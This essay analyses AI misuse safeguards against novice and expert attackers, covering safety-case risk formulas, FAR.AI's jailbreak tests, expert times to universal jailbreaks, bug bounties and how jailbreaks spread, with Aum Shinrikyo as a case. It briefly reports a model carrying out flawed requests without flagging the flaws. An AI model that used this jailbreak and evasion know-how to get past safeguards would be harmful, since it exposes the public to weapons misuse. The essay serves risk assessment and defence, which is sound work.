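A developer could reply that most people who try to misuse a model are probably not experts, so safeguards against novices should be built first. In the example, this is correct if attacks by novices and experts do equal harm, because the first layer stops 865 of the 1,000 attackers, 855 of them novices. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) allows similar reasoning, since evidence that misuse attempts are unlikely can justify weaker safeguards.

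Whether the reply holds depends on how much harm the model adds per attempt, through both a higher chance of success and greater damage. Before any safeguards there are 19 novices for every expert, so novices account for most of the added harm unless the model adds more than 19 times as much harm to an expert's attempt. The ratio may be well below 19 for experts who would usually succeed without the model. But in the earlier made-up case, where a model raised novices' chance of success by about one percentage point and trained attackers' by 20, the ratio was about 20 before counting any difference in damage.

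The break-even point also falls with each added layer. After one layer, experts account for most of the remaining harm if each of their attempts adds more than about 2.4 times as much as a novice's. After two layers, they account for most of it even if each attempt adds only a third as much. The reply is therefore a good argument for the first layer's target, but it gives little reason to set the same target for the third unless experts are extremely rare or the model barely helps them.

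It also assumes that novices can't borrow an expert's methods. Littlewood and Strigini point out that attackers control the mix of attacks, and that once someone finds a hole, others may exploit it heavily until the defenders fix it. If an expert publishes a jailbreak and novices can use it as well as the expert can, a novice's chance of passing all three layers rises from 0.1% to 51%. If one novice in ten used it, the number of attackers who get through would rise from about 27 to 75. Most of them would then be novices, who would have the model's answers but still lack the expert's laboratory skills.

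## Turning an assumed attacker into an estimate of risk

A developer can't estimate how much harm to expect from the share of attackers who get past a model's safeguards alone. Some attackers give up while looking for a jailbreak, and others get the answers they wanted but then fail in the laboratory. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out a way to turn assumptions about an attacker into an estimate of annual harm. The paper is a collaboration between two AI safety organisations, Redwood Research and MATS, as well as MIT and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

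Shah and colleagues distinguish two kinds of safety case for misuse. A developer can argue that its model isn't capable enough to cause serious harm, or it can accept that it is and argue that safeguards keep the danger under control. Clymer and colleagues give an example of the second kind, in which an imaginary developer has a model that could help people cause large-scale harm and wants to show that, with safeguards in place, the expected harm stays below a threshold T. T might be a number of deaths or a sum of money per year. To set T, the developer has to put a figure on a verbal risk level such as OpenAI's High.

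The case follows five steps from the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. A developer states what its safeguards must achieve, describes them, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and then decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. The institute suggests that the developer name the threat actors and any other assumptions in the first step, but leaves the choice of attacker to the developer. The principles don't cover model theft.

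### The assumed novice

Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000. This is a weaker attacker than the one in OpenAI's High threshold, who has basic relevant training. A misuse attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it, because the calculation assumes that nobody succeeds sooner. That assumption is safe for a beginner trying to grow a pathogen, but a microbiologist who needs only one more answer could succeed sooner.

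The same assumptions shape the safeguards. The imaginary developer buys black-market jailbreaks that cost less than a novice might conceivably spend. The developer can leave a $50,000 jailbreak on sale, even though a team with a million dollars could easily afford it.

The developer also retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks. Its experts judge that a novice can't benefit from more than three answers a day, so a new jailbreak should give a novice only a few useful answers before it stops working. Five people working on different parts of a project could use many more answers in that time.

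### The calculation

The estimate has five main inputs:

- a, the expected number of attempts per year
- D, the expected damage from a successful attempt
- f(t), the probability distribution of the time that attackers will invest
- p(t), the chance that an attempt succeeds if the attacker invests time t, with separate curves for no AI, an unprotected model and a model with safeguards
- E(r), the time an attacker needs to get r requests past the safeguards

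Specialists in the threat estimate the first three, along with the success curve without AI. Tests of the model's dangerous capabilities help them estimate the curve for the unprotected model. To measure evasion times, a red team tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests while the developer records how long this takes. The developer tests account bans separately and adds the delay they would cause.

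The expected harm per year is then:

Risk = a × D × ∫₀^∞ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral is the average chance of success per attempt. It takes the chance of success for each length of time an attacker might spend, weights it by the share of attackers who spend that long, and adds up the results. Clymer and colleagues define uplift as the risk with the safeguarded model minus the risk with no model, so they measure it in expected harm.

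The paper's printed equation for the risk without AI seems to contain a mistake. It uses the success curve labelled "pre", which belongs to the unprotected model. The definitions include a separate curve, labelled "none", for a world without the assistant, but no equation uses it. As printed, uplift would be the safeguarded model's risk minus the unprotected model's risk. It would be negative whenever safeguards reduced risk, and the model would seem to make the world safer. The "none" curve is almost certainly the one intended, because it fits both the definitions and the paper's description of the method.

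Safeguards enter the calculation by moving the success curve to the right:

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

Q is the number of requests a novice makes per week when nothing blocks them, so r requests take r/Q weeks. Suppose a novice makes ten requests a week and needs 200 answers, which takes 20 weeks with an unprotected model. If getting those requests past the safeguards takes another 30 weeks, the novice reaches the same chance of success after 50 weeks. In this calculation, safeguards only delay answers, without making them less useful, and they work because some attackers give up.

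### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an attacker always succeeds after 100 weeks without AI or 20 weeks with an unprotected model, and never sooner. Patience follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 15 weeks, so the share of attackers still trying after t weeks is e^(−t/15). The integral then equals the share who last long enough to succeed. For simplicity, the example ignores the two-week minimum. The last column assumes ten attempts a year.

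| Situation | Weeks needed | Share who succeed | Successful attacks per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 100 | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| Unprotected model | 20 | 26.4% | 2.6 |
| Safeguards that cost a novice 30 extra weeks | 50 | 3.6% | 0.36 |
| The same safeguards, costing a skilled attacker 2 extra weeks | 22 | 23.1% | 2.3 |

The safeguards remove 87% of the uplift for the novice but only 13% for the skilled attacker. If the developer's limit were one additional successful attack every two years, it could release the model based on the novice estimate. But ten skilled attackers a year would carry out more than four times as many additional successful attacks as the limit allows.

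The last row changes only the time needed to get past the safeguards, but a skilled attacker would also get further without AI. Suppose this person needs 30 weeks alone, 15 with the unprotected model and 17 with the safeguarded one. The chances of success are then 13.5%, 36.8% and 32.2%. The unprotected model adds 23 percentage points to the skilled attacker's chance, slightly less than the 26 it adds to the novice's. With safeguards, the model adds 19 points for the skilled attacker and 3 for the novice. A developer could therefore be right that its unprotected model helps novices most and still release a product that mainly helps skilled attackers.

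### The claims about attackers

The safety case breaks its conclusion down into smaller claims, several of which concern attackers. In the paper's summary, one of these is that the model can cause this kind of harm only by helping novices along the route the developer has studied. The version in the full safety case doesn't mention novices and is only that no other route could push the risk over the threshold.

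The calculation depends on the summary's stronger claim because the number of attempts, the level of patience and the success curves all describe novices. If trained people use the same route, the estimate can be too low even if the full version's claim is true. The only evidence listed for the claim is experts' assessment of the capability tests, and those tests may also fail to account for trained people if the tests were built around novices.

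The developer also has to show that its red teamers are, on average, more competent than the novices they represent, have at least the same resources, and have a strong incentive to succeed. If so, real novices should take at least as long to get past the safeguards, so the red team's times are a cautious estimate of how long novices would need.

Clymer and colleagues try to ensure this through hiring, pay and rules. The developer hires contractors with a record of breaking safeguards, pays them bonuses for breaking more and drops those who do much worse than the rest. The contractors own no shares in the company. They can attempt the easiest requests first and resubmit answers until they score highly enough, whereas a real attacker needs particular answers in a useful order and has nobody to grade them.

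Comparing averages could still underestimate the risk. If half the novices lost no time to the safeguards and the other half lost 60 weeks, the average delay would still be 30 weeks, but 13.4% would succeed instead of 3.6%. A developer that reported only its red team's average would make this error. Clymer and colleagues avoid it by using the full distribution of evasion times in their formula.

Hiring better red teamers would not by itself make the estimate valid for experts, because the requests also represent a novice's project. In the example, getting 200 answers takes 30 extra weeks, or about a day each. If every answer takes the same time, someone who needs only 13 loses two weeks. The skilled attacker in the table could therefore be no better at jailbreaking than the novice and just have fewer questions to ask. Having fewer questions would save less time if most of the work went into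 finding one universal jailbreak, since the first answer would then take nearly as long as all 200. To cover experts, the developer would need requests that an expert would make and new estimates of patience and success.

Another claim in the safety case is that the safeguards will stay in place. The evidence for this is a judgment that no outsider is likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove them. This judgment excludes a state programme that steals the model weights.

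### If a universal jailbreak appears

More people look for jailbreaks once a model is public, so the developer keeps its red team working after release and lets it search social media and black markets for new methods. If the estimated risk is on course to reach the threshold, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues chose one month arbitrarily, but they test whether it is short enough by simulating a deployment in which attempts begin at random times and a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With their example inputs, the risk takes three months to pass the threshold, so a developer that responds within one month stays below it.

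Novices need time to make use of the jailbreak, so their effect is delayed, but people already partway through an attempt benefit immediately. In the patience example, work that took 50 weeks now takes 20, so if progress is steady, everyone still trying moves 2.5 times as fast. If the model has been available for at least a year, the expected rate of successful attacks immediately rises to 2.5 times its former level, and reaches nearly four times that level by the end of the month. A one-month response is therefore adequate only for a developer that starts far enough below its limit. A developer whose limit was five times the normal risk would have time to respond, but one whose limit was twice the normal risk would exceed it on the first day.

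The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how often people make attempts. This is doubtful if the method is on a public forum, where it could encourage people who had not planned to try. For the skilled attacker in the table, though, the jailbreak would change little, because the safeguards added only two weeks to an attempt.

### How far to trust the estimate

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of safety case is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests, because the developer probably couldn't respond in time. They leave these fast-moving threats as an open problem. They also warn that if there are many routes to a harm, the developer will struggle to write a representative set of requests. The developer could instead test an especially easy harmful task, on the reasoning that attackers who can't get help with that probably can't get help with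 harder ones.

They describe the calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They concede that some of its assumptions are false, but a developer can choose values that overstate the risk. Too much caution would cause repeated false alarms, which would burden developers for no benefit. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the UK AI Security Institute presents the method as one of several options and expects developers to adapt it to other threat models.

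The risk estimate depends heavily on inputs such as novices' patience. With the assumed mean of 15 weeks, 3.6% of novices would succeed despite the safeguards. With a mean of 30 weeks, 18.9% would, and with 10 weeks, only 0.7%. Past terrorist plots are a poor guide to how long someone would keep working with a chatbot, so a developer could defend any of these figures.

Clymer and colleagues hold the number of attempts fixed and let AI affect only the time an attacker needs. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the research organisation SaferAI, estimates how AI changes each of four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes per year, the chance of success and the damage. It can therefore account for people who would not have attempted an attack without AI.

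Murray and colleagues get many of these estimates by questioning specialists. For example, they might ask how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain piece of malware if its AI model could solve one benchmark task but nothing harder. To test whether an expert reviewer would notice bad numbers, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but they tested only one reviewer, and the numbers concerned attacks without AI, for which historical records exist.

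When SaferAI applied the method to cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, nine specialists' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than for probabilities. This is a problem for the formula in the safety case, which multiplies the other terms by the number of attempts and the damage, so a tenfold disagreement about the number of attempts produces a tenfold disagreement about the risk. SaferAI advises against using its exact numbers for decisions. It also found no consistent tendency across its nine attack scenarios for AI to help low-skilled attackers more than high-skilled ones.

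Consulting more specialists may be difficult. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, few people understand both AI development and the fields where harm might occur, and formal procedures for collecting their estimates are expensive. Language models could supply estimates more cheaply. The report cites work in which the models' estimates of cybersecurity risks were coherent and plausible in direction, but also work that found model estimates unreliable in some respects.

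Experiments can narrow some of the uncertainty, but only for attackers who resemble the participants. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) compared non-experts' plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, written with and without a model's help. Participants in the biological part had taken at least one college-level course in a subject such as microbiology but had not completed a degree in the field. Specialists scored the plans without knowing which group had written them. The study confirmed a material improvement only for radiological weapons.

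Those entry rules exclude a biology graduate, who counts as a novice under Anthropic's lower threshold, so the result doesn't show how much the model would help that person. Gupta and colleagues also measured the quality of plans, whereas the safety case needs an estimate of the chance of success after a given number of weeks. A developer would have to use expert judgment to estimate that chance from the quality of the plans.

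There is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are good enough. GovAI's technical report *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* sketches combined "safeguard levels" for judging a deployment against different threat actors. A developer could similarly run the formula separately for each class of attacker and add the results. In the example, the safeguarded model raises the chance of success by 19 percentage points for the skilled attacker who would need 30 weeks without help, and by about 3.4 points for the novice. If successful attacks do equal damage, skilled attackers account for most of the added harm once they make at least one attempt for every five by novices.

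## Refusals and classifiers against casual, persistent and expert attackers

Anyone who tries to misuse a model on its developer's servers has to get past the model's refusals, and usually classifiers as well. Developers train a model to refuse using examples of requests it should decline, mixed with similar ones it should answer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the company bases its biology examples on scenarios of how someone might make a weapon. The training therefore concentrates on the requests OpenAI expects attackers to make.

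Classifiers catch some of what refusals miss. For Sol and Terra, the two larger GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI added classifiers that work on the numbers the model computes while it writes. If the classifiers suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether to block it. OpenAI trains refusals and classifiers separately so that they share fewer mistakes, but both depend on the same threat model.

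Casual attackers rarely get past refusals and classifiers. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research non-profit, sent 360 harmful requests to each of four leading models, ten times each and without a jailbreak, to imitate someone who repeats a question until the model answers (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). Half of the requests made the harmful aim obvious, and none of these worked on any model. The other 180 asked for specialised technical information without stating an aim. Of these, 15 worked at least once on xAI's Grok 4.5, one on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, one on GPT-5.6 Sol and none on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Grok 4.5 accounts for almost all of the difference between the two halves, but the result fits the idea that refusals are weaker against requests worded as a specialist would word them.

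Persistent attackers reword their requests instead of repeating them. OpenAI expects "persistent probing" to be the main route to severe biological or chemical harm. It assumes that an attacker would need tailored help with many steps, so frequent refusals and bans would slow the project down. It worries less about a single answer getting past one layer of safeguards.

Refusals are much more likely to stop an attacker who needs many answers than one who needs a single answer. On OpenAI's test of difficult biology questions with both good and bad uses, GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely 91.1% of the time without help from classifiers. As a rough illustration, suppose each rewording has an independent 8.9% chance of getting an unsafe answer. Someone who needs one answer and tries ten wordings has a 61% chance of success. Someone who needs 20 different answers and tries ten wordings for each has about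 a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting them all. Real attempts aren't independent, and classifiers and bans would lower both figures, but the gap between the two attackers would remain. Developers concentrate on universal jailbreaks because one working method would unlock all 20 answers, which removes most of that gap.

OpenAI's threat model for GPT-5.6 also includes experts who want help with known biological threats, a case its published thresholds don't cover. Such an expert may need only one answer, so the reasoning about persistent probing is less reassuring here.

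### OpenAI's default for biology

OpenAI's policy on biology questions assumes a novice attacker when a request has both good and bad uses. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) says OpenAI's models should refuse explicitly harmful requests. For requests with both good and bad uses, such as questions about virology experiments or genetic engineering, the default for the general public is to give high-level insights that help experts while "withholding sufficient detail to prevent novice misuse". Examples of risky detail include step-by-step instructions and help with failed laboratory work.

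Novices lack step-by-step detail. If a model explains in general terms why one approach to an experiment works better than another, someone who has never worked in a laboratory still can't do the experiment. But an expert who has spent six months on the worse approach can work out the steps, so the general explanation could be the only thing they were missing.

The default does stop some experts. The radicalised microbiologist described earlier, whose experiment keeps failing at one step, needs the kind of laboratory help that OpenAI withholds.

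OpenAI could reply that general insights are already in textbooks and review articles, so withholding them would hinder many scientists and protect very little. This argument was stronger when models knew less than specialists. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that the best ones scored up to 60% higher than people with biology PhDs on open-ended questions about subjects such as experiment design. A model that outperforms specialists may offer insights that aren't in textbooks. The institute's questions covered general biology, though, so the scores don't show how often a model's insight would help with a weapon.

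OpenAI has started to test its safeguards against more ambitious experts. It developed four scenarios involving new biological threats with outside specialists, then turned them into six harmless substitute tasks with help from trusted third parties. When red teamers attempted the tasks, the safeguards caught 93.5% of their key prompts. About one in fifteen got through, which is a low rate if an attacker needs dozens of answers but more worrying if they need only a single insight.

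OpenAI also trained its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, so that its behaviour can be adjusted for users flagged as potentially high-risk. This should help more against persistent attackers, who make many suspicious requests, than against an expert who asks one well-phrased question.

### FAR.AI's test of known jailbreaks

FAR.AI's main experiment measured how well the same four models resisted jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from published research, code repositories and online communities. These can be combined into more than 100 million different attacks, called variants. They tested 1,000 variants assembled at random and 500 assembled by hand by an experienced red teamer.

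The requests covered five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. The team first tested each variant on eight requests per field. If it succeeded on at least half of them, they tested it on 24 and then on the full set of 72. They counted a variant as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set in one or more fields.

The two groups of variants differ in size, so the table gives rates as well as counts.

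| Model | Universal among 1,000 random variants | Universal among 500 expert-guided variants | Average cost per universal jailbreak, random search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated minimum about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated minimum about $14,000 |

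Expert guidance led to about 6 times as many universal jailbreaks for Grok and 13 times as many for Gemini. The rate of universal jailbreaks rose even more, about 12-fold for Grok and 26-fold for Gemini. More than half of the experts' variants worked on Grok, and just under half worked on Gemini.

The dollar figures divide what the team spent on queries by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. An attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the expected cost of finding and confirming a single jailbreak, correcting for near-duplicates. This came to between $102 and $206 for Grok, depending on the field, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini, leaving out biology. The choice of method can change which field looks weakest. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary, gives an average of $24 for cyber jailbreaks on Grok, the lowest figure it reports,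 but by expected cost cyber is Grok's most expensive field apart from biology.

All these estimates assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, including software that judges whether an answer is harmful. They also leave out the cost of replacing banned accounts. A real novice would probably pay more, at least until someone shared a similar toolkit.

FAR.AI's estimated minimum for the two strongest models offers limited reassurance, because the safety case by Clymer and colleagues assumes a novice with up to $30,000, about twice that amount. Finding no universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants is also statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, which would mean 300,000 working variants out of 100 million possible ones. There may also be none, and a sample of this size is too small to tell.

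### What the test leaves out

Timm and colleagues excluded adaptive attacks, in which the attacker keeps changing a method in response to what the model does. Such attacks can be especially effective against well-defended models, but running them across the whole test would have cost too much. FAR.AI therefore says its headline figures assume a low-effort attacker. The results show whether a model withstands a fixed set of accessible methods, but give little indication of how it would cope with a skilled person who attacked it for a week.

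According to Penligent, a security vendor, the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's release, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the reported attacks, but the institute expected further red teaming to find similar ones. FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the week after its release and found no universal jailbreaks. The results may differ partly because of OpenAI's fixes and partly because the institute's testers could develop new methods for this particular model. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so adaptive attacks don't always need an expert's continuous attention.

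Expert guidance mostly made attacks on known weak points more effective, and Timm and colleagues conclude that it did not uncover different kinds of weakness. Across the ten combinations of the two weaker models and five fields, the success rates of random and expert-guided variants had a rank correlation of 0.93, so both did best in nearly the same combinations. The study's design made this result likely, because the red teamer had to use the same building blocks as the random search and spread the variants evenly over the main types of attack. One person also designed the whole expert set. An expert free to invent new attacks might find different weaknesses, as the institute's testers seem to have done.

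Expertise in FAR.AI's test also means skill at jailbreaking, which is separate from knowledge of biology or chemistry. OpenAI pairs red teamers with biologists for its most sophisticated tests, because most people in each group lack the other's skills. FAR.AI had specialists review half of its requests but did not check whether the models' answers were accurate. Its counts therefore measure how often safeguards failed, but not how much the answers would have helped an attacker.

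The 75% rule also reflects the needs of an attacker who wants many answers and so needs a method that works on nearly everything. An expert with one question could use a method that fails two times in three, but FAR.AI would not count that method. The absence of universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore doesn't mean that no harmful answer got through.

Biology was the best-defended field, probably because all four developers use classifiers for it. Random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models, and on Grok 4.5 the expert-guided variants found none either. Without any jailbreak, the developers' systems blocked between 81% and 100% of the biology requests before the model began to answer. Gemini's system blocked almost none of the requests in the other four fields.

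But the scoring software was also least reliable in biology. People who checked a sample of answers found that it had missed a third of the successful biology jailbreaks, compared with 11% of the cyber ones. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count. The misses may not be spread evenly, and the test recorded ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. Still, a count of zero is weaker evidence in biology than in cyber.

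### How many hours an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute measures safeguards by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. It compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. The experts broke the first in 10 minutes with a publicly known method. The second took them more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new method. By then, the institute had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, and the jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

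These gains were uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of the institute's researchers, gives times of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A developer that quotes only its biology figure could mislead readers about how well its model resists other misuse.

Seven hours, about one working day, is a minor obstacle for a team that can hire a skilled jailbreaker. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack but gives no figure. Any estimate of risk depends heavily on that figure, because the barrier to novices could be weak or fairly strong. If a novice took ten times as long, the attack would take 70 hours to develop, or under two weeks of full-time work. With the average patience of 15 weeks assumed in the earlier example, 89% of novices would still be trying by then. If a novice took a hundred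 times as long, it would take 17.5 weeks, and only 31% would still be trying.

The measurements also predate the newest safeguards. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 chip. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran those tests itself, and a higher refusal rate can't be converted directly into the hours an expert would need to get past the safeguards.

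### What the bug bounties show

OpenAI also pays outsiders to find universal jailbreaks. Its *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) invited people with experience in red teaming, security or chemical and biological risk to find one prompt that would make the model answer ten safety questions. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced this to five questions and offered $25,000 to the first person to get them all answered without triggering moderation. The *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026), announced on 9 July, made the programme permanent and private and raised the reward to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

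OpenAI didn't say in its July announcement whether anyone had won. A higher reward could mean that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, or that OpenAI wanted to attract better testers after someone did. Without the number of participants, their hours and their successes, the bounty is weak evidence of how hard the model is to break.

The size of the bounty also matters somewhat, because OpenAI is competing with anyone else who might buy a jailbreak. The novice with $30,000 could have outbid the old reward but couldn't match the new one. However, several novices could buy copies of the same jailbreak, and a seller might then earn more from them than from OpenAI. The bounty still gives honest researchers a reason to report what they find, and participants have to sign a confidentiality agreement, which makes a leak less likely.

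### How jailbreaks spread from experts to novices

An expert has to discover a jailbreak only once. For the 10-minute result, the institute's testers only had to find and apply a method that someone else had published. FAR.AI says a person could find the building blocks of some of its successful attacks in about fifteen minutes with a search engine. A safeguard that takes an expert many hours to break may therefore be easy for novices to break if the expert posts the method.

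Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to work less well, because developers fix the ones that circulate widely, and so adapted the underlying ideas instead. A novice may not know how to do that, but a toolkit like FAR.AI's could do it for them by automatically assembling and testing new combinations. The random search combined building blocks without any judgment about which to choose, and still broke Grok 6.3% of the time. If someone released such a toolkit, novices could keep generating new jailbreaks after developers fixed earlier ones.

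The benefit also depends on how many answers the user needs. Suppose a working jailbreak appears every two months and the developer fixes each one after a week. At three useful answers a day, each week yields 21 answers. The novice in the earlier example, who needs 200, would need ten of these weeks, spread over about a year and a half. The skilled attacker, who needs 13, would finish within five days of the first jailbreak appearing.

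A trained biologist with no jailbreaking experience is more dangerous with a published jailbreak than most novices are, because novices still lack an expert's practical skills. Developers who track the spread of jailbreaks because many novices might use them should also consider the smaller number of trained people who lack only a jailbreak.

Attackers can also switch to another model. Someone who fails with Claude Fable 5 can try Grok 4.5, and FAR.AI's results suggest that this would often work for chemical weapons or explosives. Strong safeguards on one model then mainly prevent misuse of capabilities that its rivals lack. A low-effort attacker would gain much less by switching in biology, where random search didn't break the safeguards of any of the four models.

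## Moderately skilled attackers between the novice and the state programme

A biologist using someone else's jailbreak knows far more than a novice but has far less money and staff than a government. Many possible attackers are in a similar position. Some work alone, like the radicalised microbiologist described earlier. Others belong to small groups in which one member has the expertise and the rest provide money, premises and labour. The largest are sects and criminal organisations that can recruit graduates and buy equipment through companies they own.

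Moderately skilled attackers already have part of what a weapon requires, so they may need less from a model than a novice does. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) argue in the review article *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that lone actors mainly gain information and help with failed experiments, while organised groups can pool skills and facilities to put the same information to use. If so, a group's average skill matters less than whether any member can act on the model's answers.

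Trained people already appear to be trying to misuse models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers biological misuse along with skilled cyber criminals and other threats. According to the radio station WDBO, the cases include unnamed actors who tried to use Anthropic's models for research that could have led to biological weapons. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* identifies them as scientific researchers, though its claim that they used the models "to develop biological weapons" is stronger than WDBO's account. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so they don't show what share of attackers have scientific training.

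### Aum Shinrikyo

The best-known attacker of this kind is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect whose spending on sarin was discussed earlier. By 1995 it had about 10,000 followers in Japan and more in Russia, and it bought chemicals and equipment through companies it owned. Its chief chemist, Masami Tsuchiya, had a master's degree in organic chemistry. Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, had been a graduate student in virology. The sect's scientists fit the profile of a moderately skilled attacker well, although it had far more money than the few million dollars usually assumed for one.

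Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons failed. The sect tried to produce botulinum toxin from 1990, and in 1993 it sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of a building in Tokyo. Neither effort is known to have killed anyone. Scientists later found that the anthrax was a strain used in animal vaccines, which is practically harmless to people.

The sect did better with chemistry. Its sarin killed eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. But its factory for making sarin by the tonne never worked properly. The sect rushed the subway attack because it expected a police raid, and members used impure sarin and a crude method of release.

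Advice from a current AI model might have prevented some of these failures. Endo had trained in virology but was working with bacteria, and Chan and colleagues suggest that experts in adjacent fields can use AI to bridge such gaps. A knowledgeable adviser could also have warned him that the anthrax strain might be harmless. But advice alone could not have supplied a dangerous strain, repaired a faulty factory or given the sect more time before the raid.

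A model might not have pointed out a mistake that nobody asked about, either. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model often detected scientific flaws in testers' requests but carried out the requests anyway. If Endo had not suspected a problem with his strain, a model might have given him a detailed plan for using it.

### The gap between the thresholds

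Suppose a model had helped Tsuchiya make sarin faster and in larger amounts. Sarin is a known agent and Tsuchiya was not a novice, so this help would fall into the gap between OpenAI's Tiers 2 and 3 noted earlier.

Tier 1, the lowest, includes a model that "provides minor uplift or lowers barriers to experts". "Minor" applies only to uplift, so a model that greatly lowered barriers for experts would still fit. OpenAI's Tier 1 examples include step-by-step guidance with specific parameters and help with common failures. OpenAI's 2025 biology policy withholds much the same kinds of detail from the public to prevent misuse by novices.

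The examples for Tier 2 partly close the gap. They include information that enables successful troubleshooting, similar to what a subject-matter expert could provide in conversation. A model that could advise Tsuchiya this well might therefore reach Tier 2 because of its general ability, but only if OpenAI concluded that novices could use that ability too.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closer to describing this attacker. Its upper threshold describes a well-funded team with recent PhDs, which the company considers a realistic kind of attacker. Aum had enough money to fit that description, but the threshold covers only new weapons, so it would have excluded Aum's sarin.

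A model can also give considerable help to the team described in the upper threshold and still fall below that threshold. In April 2026, when the threshold referred to "significant help", Anthropic acknowledged that on a very literal reading Claude Mythos Preview and many other models already provided it, because they made such teams more productive in general. The company said this reading didn't match the risks it had in mind and that it would probably revise the policy. The May revision introduced the current test, which is whether a model can replace a scarce specialist. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams developing new biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success", but placed the model below the threshold.

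Anthropic wanted a higher threshold because one that every useful research assistant crosses doesn't help a developer decide when to strengthen its safeguards. But a model can stay below the higher threshold and still make a dangerous team considerably more likely to succeed.

### Whether safeguards for novices are enough

OpenAI could reply that the gap has little practical effect because safeguards built to stop novices apply to everyone. A classifier that blocks instructions for making a nerve agent blocks them for a chemist as well as a student. OpenAI could also point out that its threat model for GPT-5.6 includes experts working with known agents.

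This is a good reply for requests that novices and trained people have in common, but it is weaker for the narrow technical questions that only trained people ask. Anthropic's decisions about Mythos 5 suggest that the difference matters. The company released the model to the public as Claude Fable 5 with its existing safeguards against novices and new classifiers that restrict advanced biology research. It added the classifiers because it was concerned about new weapons, even though it thought the model was below the upper threshold. They would have been unnecessary if the existing safeguards had been enough for trained teams.

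The reply also assumes that the developer has switched the safeguards on, but a developer that tests the model only with novices may not do so.

A recent test by Reflection, another AI developer, shows how this could happen. For its *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026, Reflection asked novices to plan the reconstruction of a virus that could serve as a weapon. It compared the help they got from its Beam model with the help they got from another model, Kimi K3. The trial was small, had no laboratory work and produced no statistically significant result. Reflection nevertheless concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. A small trial with one extreme result can't show that there is no effect, and this one didn't measure how much the models would help a trained biologist. The trial was only one input to Reflection's assessment, and the company says it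 has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

### Trials with novices

The strongest evidence about novices comes from the 153-person laboratory trial mentioned earlier. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience and gave them an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. About half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models of mid-2025, without safety classifiers. Participants received safety training but had to work out for themselves how to complete five tasks modelled on the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

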